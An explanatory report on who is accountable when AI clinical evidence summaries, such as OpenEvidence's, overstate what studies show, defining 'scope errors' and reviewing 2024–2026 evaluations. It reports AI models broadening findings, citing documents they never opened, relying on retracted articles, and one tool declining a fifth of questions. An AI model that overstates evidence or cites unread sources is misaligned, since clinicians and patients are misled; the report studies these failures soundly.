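# Accountability for AI-Generated Clinical Evidence Summaries

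## How AI evidence summaries are made and who handles them

An AI evidence summary is an AI-generated text that condenses medical studies, reviews or guidelines to answer a clinician's question. The clinician types the question in ordinary language and receives a few paragraphs with references. In the United States, the tools that write these summaries were little known in early 2024 but in everyday use by 2026, and hospitals are now connecting them to patients' records.

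An AI evidence summary can contain the same kinds of errors as any medical text. It can also make a scope error, a claim broader than the underlying study supports, such as recommending a drug for all adults when researchers tested it only in the elderly. If a doctor acts on such a claim and the patient is harmed as a result, responsibility is hard to assign because many people have handled the claim. Responsibility depends largely on where the error arose, so it helps to know how the tools work.

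### From question to cited answer

Most of the tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a document collection and then writes its answer from the passages it finds. Without retrieval, a language model writes from patterns it learned in training and can invent facts or references. Retrieval gives the model real documents to work from, but the method doesn't ensure that every sentence of the answer stays within them. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), a review of the most popular tool, therefore overstates the benefit when it credits retrieval with overcoming the problem of invention.

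In an example from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two unnamed AI systems answer the question of which laboratory tests a patient should have every year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery.

The first chance of a mistake is in the query. This one leaves out which operation the patient had, how long ago, and whether she is pregnant or already short of some vitamin, so the system must either cover all cases or assume one. Users can't see some of these assumptions. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for Canadian health librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) found that the tool's answers often assume the user practices in the United States unless the user specifies otherwise. Newer versions can automatically fill gaps in the query from the patient's record, but this can also add outdated information.

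The tool then searches for sources. General chatbots search the open web, while specialist tools search a narrower collection, some of it public and some licensed from journals. The collection may lack a key document, or the search may rank an old guideline above its replacement. In April 2026, Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence for an in-depth report on cervical screening in women aged 18 to 30, and four weeks later they asked again from the same account. The first report had 13 references, 12 of them American, and the second had 23.

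The system selects the passages that best match the query from the documents it finds. Matching depends largely on similarity of wording and meaning, which doesn't show that a passage is reliable. The system may select a sentence from a study's abstract without the table later in the paper that limits the finding to certain patients.

The model then writes the answer. In the bariatric example, the two systems' answers differ even though both cite guidance from the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery. In one answer, the recommended schedule is blood tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second, and annually after that. In the other, it is every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. One answer includes thiamine (vitamin B1) in the yearly panel for everyone, while the other includes it only for patients with vomiting, poor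 intake or other risk factors. Each version may well come from a real passage, perhaps in different documents. But a clinician who saw only one answer would not know about the other, and would order different tests depending on which one they saw.

Last, the system attaches citations. An invented reference is fairly easy to catch, since the link leads nowhere, but it is harder to spot a real article that does not support the sentence beside it. *OpenEvidence: qui l'utilise* (2026), a commentary for French-speaking doctors, reports that an October 2026 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA* made the point that a reference does not guarantee that the tool read the source correctly or that the source fits the patient.

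Martyniuk and McNeil note that the same question can produce different answers on different days, computers or accounts. The software also changes. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence version they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because it had no version number. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company had unveiled three new models by September. Unless someone saved the original answer, a person investigating an injury may not be able to recover it by asking again.

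### The evidence behind the answer

The tools draw on several kinds of document, including trial reports, systematic reviews and guidelines. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck in everything except the treatment. A large enough difference in results then points to the treatment as the cause. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question using a search method fixed in advance, judge their quality and often pool their results. To produce a guideline, a panel weighs the evidence along with costs, risks and patients' preferences, and recommends what to do.

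Clinicians learn to break a treatment question into four parts, known by the acronym PICO: the population (which patients), the intervention (which treatment), the comparison (against what) and the outcome (measured how, and when). A trial's results are direct evidence only for the combination it studied. Applying them to other patients, doses or outcomes requires an inference, which is often reasonable but which somebody has to make and defend.

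A treatment's benefit can be reported as a relative or an absolute reduction in risk, and confusing the two is a common way to mislead. In an invented trial of a blood-thinning drug in people over 65 who have already had a stroke, 8% of patients on placebo have another stroke within two years, against 6% of those on the drug. The relative risk is 6/8 = 0.75, which is a relative reduction of 25%. The absolute reduction is 8% − 6% = 2 percentage points, so doctors must treat 1/0.02 = 50 people to prevent one stroke. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in 0.5% of patients, treating 1,000 people like those in the trial prevents 20 strokes and causes 5 serious bleeds.

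In healthier people whose risk of stroke is 0.8%, the same drug would lower the risk to 0.6%, assuming the relative reduction still holds. Among 1,000 such people, it would prevent 2 strokes and still cause 5 bleeds. "Cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter" would be true of both groups, but the drug would do more harm than good in the healthier group if a bleed is as bad as a stroke.

Reviewers also grade how much confidence a result deserves. The most common system, GRADE, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers mark it down for flaws in the studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and indirectness, meaning that the studies' patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not assign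 the treatment, normally starts at low. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that applies GRADE to the literature in real time, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). These grades help readers judge the sources, but not whether the sentence citing a source accurately reflects it.

### The products in late 2026

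The best usage data are for OpenEvidence, which is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada and funded by advertising. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study by Anupam Jena and colleagues covering 952,008 American clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who had sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). The study had federal funding, but three of its authors came from OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out.

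The company's own figures are higher. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports them as more than 42 million questions in a month and use by nearly two-thirds of American doctors. The physicians in the *JAMA* study make up a little over half of a profession of roughly a million. The two counts cover different periods and may define a user differently, so they could both be correct, but only the lower one has a published method.

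Treatment and management made up a third of physicians' questions, and diagnosis about 14%. Nonalgorithmic reports that the share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% in the lowest field to 88% in emergency medicine. Physicians in their first decade after graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers. So clinicians often use the platform to read about treatments they do not know well, where a sentence that overstates the evidence is hardest to notice. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients.

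UpToDate, published by Wolters Kluwer, is an older reference work in which named physicians write and revise articles on clinical topics. Its AI version, UpToDate Expert AI, writes answers from that material. *Wolters Kluwer Acquires AgileMD for Up to $100M* (Pennic, 2026) repeats the company's figure that more than 2,700 American hospitals and health systems have adopted the AI version since September 2025. The figure does not show how many clinicians use it.

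Doximity, a professional network for American doctors, offers Doximity Ask, which can show physicians its AI answer together with UpToDate's expert-written text under an October 2026 agreement, according to *Doximity and Wolters Kluwer Sign Partnership to Bring UpToDate to Doximity Ask* (2026). Vera Health, which sells a rival tool, lists AMBOSS, a medical reference and exam-preparation service that began in Germany, among the leading alternatives to OpenEvidence. At four sites, 56 clinicians are trying the publisher Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI with patients' charts. The early evaluations measured how useful clinicians found it, and patient outcomes have not yet been reported, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026).

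Clinicians also use general chatbots. In April 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which provides citations and checks users' professional status, and many hospitals run assistants built on general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that more than 80% of physicians use some kind of AI in their work. Many use both specialist and general tools. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. A rule that covered only specialist products would not apply to those second opinions.

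### The chain from study to patient

The process begins with the researchers who conduct the study. They know whom they enrolled and what they measured, and they choose how strongly to word the conclusion. The journal reviews, edits and publishes their report, and corrects it if necessary. Guideline panels and systematic reviewers often each restate the result before an AI system summarizes it.

The developer, the company that builds and supplies the tool, decides which documents the system searches, which model writes the summaries, and how prominently limits and warnings appear. It also decides how to describe the product, and the descriptions of OpenEvidence differ. Martyniuk and McNeil quote the company calling it an "AI copilot for doctors" that helps with high-stakes decisions, and its chief executive calling it a search engine. According to its terms of use, quoted by Philip and Kurian,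 it "does not offer medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment".

The hospital's role in the chain is the least settled. Hospitals normally examine clinical software before buying it, but a doctor can open a free account without asking anyone. Stanford Medicine (2026) noted in January that doctors often bypass the usual IT gatekeepers this way. In a survey of hospitalists (doctors who care for inpatients), Bagla and colleagues (2026) found that two-thirds had started using AI without institutional oversight.

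Hospitals' role in handling AI evidence summaries is changing quickly. In December 2026 OpenEvidence offered to connect its platform to hospitals' electronic records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The company says it has partnerships with over 500 health systems and provider groups. It also says that at one of them, Cedars-Sinai, more than 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after launch (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). The offer includes a contract with the hospital that covers the privacy of patient data but not the accuracy of the answers. Still, a hospital that has connected the tool to its own records can hardly say that its doctors are using it privately.

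The clinician reads the summary, decides whether to open the sources, and acts. The patient bears the consequences, usually without having seen the summary or knowing it exists.

### Four senses of accountability

To ask who is "accountable" for a summary is to ask at least four questions, with different people entitled to an answer.

| Sense | Who calls for the answer | What sets it off | What can follow |
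|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | An injured patient, before a court | Harm from a breach of duty or a defective product | Compensation |
| Regulatory duty | A public agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration | Supplying a product that the agency regulates, even if nobody comes to harm | Required testing and reporting, penalties, removal from the market |
| Professional discipline | A licensing board or professional council | Conduct below the profession's standards | Reprimand, retraining, loss of licence |
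| Editorial responsibility | Readers and fellow researchers | A published statement that proves wrong or misleading | Correction or retraction |

Lawsuits, regulation and professional licensing can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a tool summarizes the invented stroke trial as showing that the drug "prevents stroke in adults", and a doctor prescribes the drug to a healthy 45-year-old, who has a serious bleed. The patient can sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, but may lose against all three, for example if the court finds that the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway. An agency could act against the developer even if no patient had been injured, but only if the tool falls within the agency's powers. A licensing board can discipline the doctor but not the developer, which holds no medical licence.

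Editorial responsibility fits this case least well. The journal could find its report of the trial accurate in every line and have nothing to correct. The misleading sentence was in a text that the system wrote for one reader, and probably no editor saw it. UpToDate's articles at least name their authors and disclose their interests, but Martyniuk and McNeil found neither author names nor disclosures on OpenEvidence's reports.

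## What counts as a scope error

A summary makes a scope error when it extends a claim beyond what the evidence covers. The error can be hard to detect when the reference is real and every number matches the source. Finding it means comparing the claim with the limits of the evidence. Somebody has to show that the summary was wrong in this way before anyone can answer for it.

### The definition

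A summary makes a scope error when it states a claim for patients or conditions beyond those for which the source supports it. The error is dangerous when the summary's claim covers the patient at hand but the source's evidence does not, because the clinician then relies on support that the source does not give. The same sentence does no harm to a patient whom the source also covers, so a tool can repeat an error many times before it hurts anyone. A claim that is too narrow is not a scope error, though it may keep patients from a useful treatment.

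A claim can outrun its source on seven dimensions. The examples in this table are invented.

| Dimension | The source supports | The summary asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 | It lowers blood pressure in adults |
| Treatment | 10 mg a day relieved pain | The drug relieves pain, at any dose |
| Comparison | The drug worked better than placebo | It works better than other drugs |
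| Outcome | The drug lowered cholesterol | It prevents heart attacks |
| Time | Patients kept the weight off for six months | They keep it off for good |
| Setting | Complications were rare at specialist centres | Complications are rare at any hospital |
| Certainty | The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduces falls |

Certainty differs from the rest because a summary can overstate a claim even when S and T contain the same patients. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out the GRADE system's standard wording for each level of certainty. With high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, with moderate certainty it "probably reduces" it, and with low certainty it "may reduce" it. With very low certainty the effects are "very uncertain". Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" therefore raises the stated certainty by two levels.

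One sentence can go wrong in several ways. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks. The language model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The model left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week period, and added a safety claim that is not in the researchers' concluding sentence.

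The limits of S are harder to define. S has to include people who resemble the participants in the ways that matter to the result. If it included only the participants, every useful summary would be an error, because no future patient was in the trial. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), guidance for reviewers and guideline panels, starts from the study as conducted, which may differ from the plan. If researchers hoped for a mixed population but enrolled only low-risk patients, they have direct evidence only for low-risk patients. Reviewers and panels then judge how likely the effect is to differ substantially in the people of interest. An 81-year-old may well belong in S even if the trial enrolled no one over 80, but a patient whom the researchers excluded because the drug might be dangerous for her does not.

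### A trial that excludes severe kidney disease

In an invented example, researchers test a heart drug and exclude people with severe kidney disease. Over two years, 8% of patients on placebo and 6% of those on the drug have a heart attack. As in the earlier stroke example, the relative risk is 0.75 and doctors must treat 50 people to prevent one event. The drug also increases the share of patients who have a dangerous rise in blood potassium, from 1% on placebo to 2%. Among 1,000 people treated, the drug therefore prevents 20 heart attacks and causes 10 dangerous rises in potassium, a net gain of 1 percentage point if the two events are equally bad.

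An AI evidence summary reports and cites all these figures correctly, but describes the patients as "adults with heart disease" and omits the exclusion. S is adults with heart disease but without severe kidney disease, and T is all adults with heart disease.

Failing kidneys clear potassium poorly. Suppose the drug raises the rate of the serious harm from 3% to 9% in people with severe kidney disease. Even if the full benefit carries over, treating 1,000 such patients would prevent 20 heart attacks but cause 60 serious harms, a net loss of 4 percentage points.

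The loss depends on the assumptions. The drug would still be worth taking for a patient who considers a heart attack more than three times as bad as the potassium problem. People with severe kidney disease may also have a higher risk of heart attack, which would increase the benefit. If 24% of them would have a heart attack without the drug, then at the same relative risk of 0.75 the drug would prevent heart attacks in 6%, and the benefit would equal the harm. A clinician who knew about the exclusion could weigh these possibilities and might still prescribe the drug, but nothing would prompt her to weigh them if she didn't know.

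Something similar happened with spironolactone, which the RALES trial tested in people with severe heart failure. According to *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the trial excluded patients with creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that the drug cut the risk of death by 30%. Severe hyperkalaemia (dangerously high blood potassium) occurred in 2% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. After RALES came out in September 1999, American prescriptions rose sevenfold, and 31% of the patients who received the drug had creatinine or potassium above the trial's limits.

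*Hyperkalemia* reports that hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia and the resulting deaths in hospital more than doubled in Canada. The timing alone does not prove that patients outside the trial's limits accounted for the rise, but such patients plausibly face a higher risk. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* found 55 hyperkalaemia admissions per 1,000 person-years among people with chronic kidney disease who took the drug, compared with 19 among those who did not. Doctors went beyond the trial's limits in 1999 without AI, but a summary that omits those limits makes it easier to do so unknowingly.

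### Errors that resemble it

In a scope error, the cited source is real and supports a narrower version of the claim. However good the reference is, somebody has to reword the sentence. A scope error differs from an invented citation, which leaves no source to compare with the claim, and from misattribution, in which a real source doesn't make the point at all. A misattributed claim may still be true and well supported elsewhere, in which case a better reference solves the problem.

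The clinician can also apply a correct summary to the wrong patient. If the summary says "in adults without severe kidney disease" and a doctor prescribes the drug to a patient who has the disease, the mistake is the doctor's. Responsibility is less clear when the exclusion appears four paragraphs below the recommendation. The fairest test is probably whether a clinician reading the summary at ordinary speed would connect the two.

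Relying on a retracted source is a separate type of error. A summary may match an article exactly, so that T equals S, even though the journal has withdrawn the article and it can no longer support any claim. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 test of nine free AI tools, using five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for 8 articles, and the three tools designed for research did so for none. Most clinicians would ask about a topic rather than a particular article, so the results for topic overviews matter more here. In those overviews, the tools cited the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. The researchers also tested OpenEvidence on the articles it covered, and it did well on overviews but poorly on direct questions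 about retractions.

Training data is part of the problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) traces 18,553 retracted health and biology papers and finds about 48% of them in a collection of academic papers used for training. For 115 of a sample of 145 retracted papers from the collection, it contained no mention of the retraction. A model working from memory therefore has little information about retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 retracted articles, and each answered that the article had not been retracted in more than 80% of cases. Models differ widely in how often they rely on retracted work. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested this with one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted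 articles, and DeepSeek only one. A tool that searches current databases can check an article's status, which makes reliance on retracted work easier to prevent than a scope error.

A superseded source was sound when it appeared, but later evidence has overtaken it. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) paired old recommendations with current ones to test whether models keep up with changing medical advice. It excluded any pair that described the patients in different words, so that a change of population would not be mistaken for a change of advice.

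The two errors can still overlap. Guyatt and colleagues describe antibody treatments for covid-19 that reduced deaths in trials in 2020 and 2021, which led the World Health Organization (WHO) to recommend them. When the omicron variants became dominant, laboratory tests showed the antibodies bound poorly to them, and the WHO panel issued strong recommendations against the treatments. A summary based on the old recommendation relies on a superseded source. If it also says the antibodies reduce deaths "in covid-19", without mentioning the variants in the trials, it contains a scope error.

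### How often language models overgeneralise

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Of these, 4,300 condensed abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, 200 abstracts in all, and 600 condensed 100 full-length medical articles. Coders then classed the conclusions of each original and each summary as restricted or generalised. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

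- It used a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "75%", such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".
- It reported a result in the present tense, so that "was effective" became "is effective".
- It recommended an action where the researchers had only described a finding.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first after a simple request for a summary and then after one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

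| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across all the abstracts, six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the originals. GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not. Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that got the request except Claude 3.5, and nearly doubled their odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this. To explain the general tendency, Peters told Utrecht University, for *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate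 science findings*, that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable.

The full-length articles could be compared with human summaries because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had covered the same 100 studies. Its expert writers generalised no more than the original articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the *Journal Watch* summaries. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio is larger than the ratio of percentages, so this does not mean that five times as many summaries generalised. The *Journal Watch* writers were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have generalised more.

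The coding is a rough guide to scope errors. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, advises some caution about the study's conclusions and notes that the study gives "overgeneralization" a very specific, operational meaning. Some of what the coding counts as overgeneralization is harmless. In one abstract, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective" at preventing them. This changes the past tense to the present, but few surgeons would treat anyone differently as a result. The coding can also miss dangerous omissions. "The drug reduced heart attacks in adults with heart disease" is in the past tense and recommends nothing, so it would be coded as restricted even if the trial had excluded people with severe kidney disease.

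Developers have since replaced all ten models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models, though it had seven AI systems write cited reports on general research questions, not clinical ones. A language model then compared each report's main claims with the cited documents and scored them from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or above meant that the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. Depending on the set of questions, 23–32% of claims by two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or above, compared with 45–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat high, since a human annotator who checked a sample of the flagged claims agreed with only 62% of the flags. The problem clearly persists in the newer models, but Peters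 and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude may no longer hold, though the two studies measured different things.

Singha Roy and colleagues also found that the systems often cited pages after retrieving only search snippets. One GPT-5.6 version opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Giving both models the full documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence was a partial remedy. The share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude. Neither step alone reduced overstatement nearly as much. So instructions can help, at least when they call for calibrated claims and the model has the text that states the limits.

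Sometimes the model never receives the trial's eligibility criteria. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested three models, which wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 registered trials using only the trial record. On a scale where 3 is fully faithful, the summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding claims beyond the trial data, the lowest of their six scores, although only one person did the scoring, on only 51 examples. The models received the title, a brief summary, the results and four other fields, but not the list of who could take part. They could not have reported that a trial excluded people with kidney disease unless the brief summary mentioned it.

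Newer models can recognise a difference in scope when it is shown to them. In a small test in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 consistently set aside favourable evidence that did not apply to the claim. It did less well at judging certainty. When the evidence already included a statin trial and the model was given a later analysis of that trial, it counted the analysis as independent support in four out of five runs. Counting one trial as two that agree makes the claim seem more certain than it is.

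### What readers take a general statement to mean

The definition assumes that T is clear, but it often isn't when the claim is a generic. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to some patients, most or all. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how people read such sentences. The study showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, 192 of them laypeople and most of the rest experts in psychology or biomedicine, and collected 100 sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people).

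Biomedical researchers rated the generics about half a point lower than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point higher. When asked how best to report a solid finding, 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek, like the human participants, usually chose "this study suggests".

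So the same sentence can have a narrow T for one reader and a wide T for another. For an AI evidence summary, it makes sense to define T by what a competent clinician would ordinarily understand. The results suggest that generics are less dangerous for people with research training, because they supply some of the missing limits themselves. But the study did not test practising clinicians as a group, and a doctor reading outside her specialty may not know which limits to supply, so she has less to guess if the summary states the population.

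### Extrapolating beyond the trial

Clinicians have to treat patients who were excluded from trials. *Representation of Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease in Clinical Trials* found that 884 of the cardiovascular drug trials it covered (74%) excluded some patients with chronic kidney disease, and that the share has risen since 2000. This lack of data "forces clinicians to extrapolate from healthier populations", according to *Charting the future of cardiorenal medicine*. If summaries could never apply findings beyond the people in the trial, they would have nothing to offer many of the patients who most need treatment.

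The methods literature largely supports extrapolation. Guyatt and colleagues write that relative effects rarely differ between kinds of patients, and that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none. They describe a guideline panel that found almost no studies of antibiotics for children with pancreatitis. The panel based its recommendation on studies of adults and called the evidence limited.

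That panel extrapolated without making a scope error, because it told readers what it was doing. A summary can do the same with wording such as "The trial excluded patients with severe kidney disease. The benefit may carry over to them, but their risk of high potassium is probably greater." This covers the excluded patients without claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. A summary makes a scope error when it presents such an inference as a finding, because the clinician then doesn't know there is anything to judge.

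A stable relative effect does not make the omission safe either. In the kidney example, if the drug doubles the serious harm in every group, as it did in the trial, the harm in severe kidney disease rises from 3% to 6%. The balance is 2 − 3 = −1, still a net loss, so the recommendation does not carry over even though the relative effects do. Real extrapolations can also turn out well in one respect and badly in another. *Spironolactone Improves the All-Cause Mortality and Re-Hospitalization Rates in Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports a survival benefit in heart attack patients with chronic kidney disease, but 20.5% of those on a high dose developed hyperkalaemia, compared with 5% of those on standard treatment.

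### Abstracts and guidelines that overgeneralise

Human authors overgeneralise too, so holding software to a stricter standard may seem unfair. In its style guide, the American Medical Association tells researchers to limit their conclusions to the population their sample represents. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, checked 533 studies in four leading medical journals and found at least one generalised claim in 53.5% of them, ranging from 19.1% in *JAMA* to 83.7% in *The Lancet*. The studies with generalised claims did not have larger or more international samples to justify them. Guidelines have a similar weakness. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study in which most recommendations labelled as expert opinion rested on indirect evidence that the panels had not identified as such.

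This is a good reason not to treat every scope error as the work of the tool. It also shows that "further than its source supports" can mean further than the source's wording or further than the study's evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the words of the original and did not ask whether those words were justified. A summary that faithfully repeats an exaggerated abstract is accurate by that standard, even though it contains a scope error when measured against the study's evidence. Only the evidence matters for the patient, since she is at the same risk whoever exaggerated first. Deciding who is responsible requires both comparisons, because the evidence shows whether there is an error and the source's wording shows whether the tool added it or passed it on.

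Human mistakes do not excuse the errors that the tools add. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, whereas the *Journal Watch* writers condensed the same kind of research without broadening it. In the kidney example, if the trial's abstract stated the exclusion, the tool introduced the error. If the abstract omitted the exclusion and the developer's system searched only abstracts, the researchers, the journal and the developer all contributed to the error.

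## How accurate the tools are in tests

Peters and Chin-Yee tested only how models summarise a text, but clinicians' tools must also find the text. Three large evaluations in 2026 compared specialist clinical tools with general models and reached conflicting conclusions about which are better. None scored scope errors separately. Smaller studies that compare cited sentences with their sources come closer to measuring these errors.

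### The NYU Langone study

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Spichak reported that the general models did better on all three sets of questions. Two of the sets came from public benchmarks, with 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, in which a grader checks each answer against criteria written by physicians.

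The third set was 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's own GPT-based assistant. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4.

The table's ratings of real questions come from the revised study. The benchmark scores come from the study's first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which tested the earlier models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

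| System | MedQA, 2025 | HealthBench, 2025 | Physicians' mean rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3.62 |
| GPT | 96.2% | 97.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude | 91.4% | 87.7% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which did about as well as the free AI summary on Google's search page. OpenEvidence's lowest mean score was for clarity (2.84). UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, which is unhelpful but produces no scope errors. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful content or invented facts.

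When a peer reviewer asked what kinds of mistakes explained the low scores, the researchers sorted 101 notes that the physicians had left on poor answers. Incomplete content came up 55 times, missing safety information 33 times, factual errors 20 times and "hallucination or unsupported claim" four times. The researchers had no category for claims broader than their source, and they acknowledged that they had not assessed the quality of citations. A missing exclusion could be among the 33 safety omissions only if the physician already knew about it.

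### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, arguing among other things that the public benchmark questions were probably in the general models' training data. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem before publication. They had also objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench and that an OpenAI model was grading the answers. The researchers replaced that grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they were also testing. For the public benchmarks, they queried the clinical tools in autumn 2025 but did not query the general models until February 2026.

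So the benchmark results are weak evidence. The researchers largely conceded this to the reviewers and now treat the physicians' ratings as their main result. The 100 questions used for those ratings had never been public, so no model could have trained on them.

UpToDate's publisher criticised the small sample, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and the "lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard". Both criticisms are fair, because the researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, and the physicians judged answers from their own knowledge instead of comparing them with an agreed correct answer. The physicians' agreement on individual answers was low, at 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although 89–95% of their scores were within a point of each other. Each system received 300 ratings on each dimension,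 enough for a reasonably stable average, but the ratings are a poor guide to whether any particular answer was right.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required, but declined to comment further. In the first version, Vishwanath and colleagues list consulting for Google among Oermann's interests, and the physicians rated Google's Gemini highest. Neither interest explains why all 12 physicians preferred the general models without knowing which system they were reading, but a researcher with an interest can still influence a result by choosing the questions and how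 to query each tool.

### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues found the opposite soon afterwards. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the physicians were again not told which system wrote which answer. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

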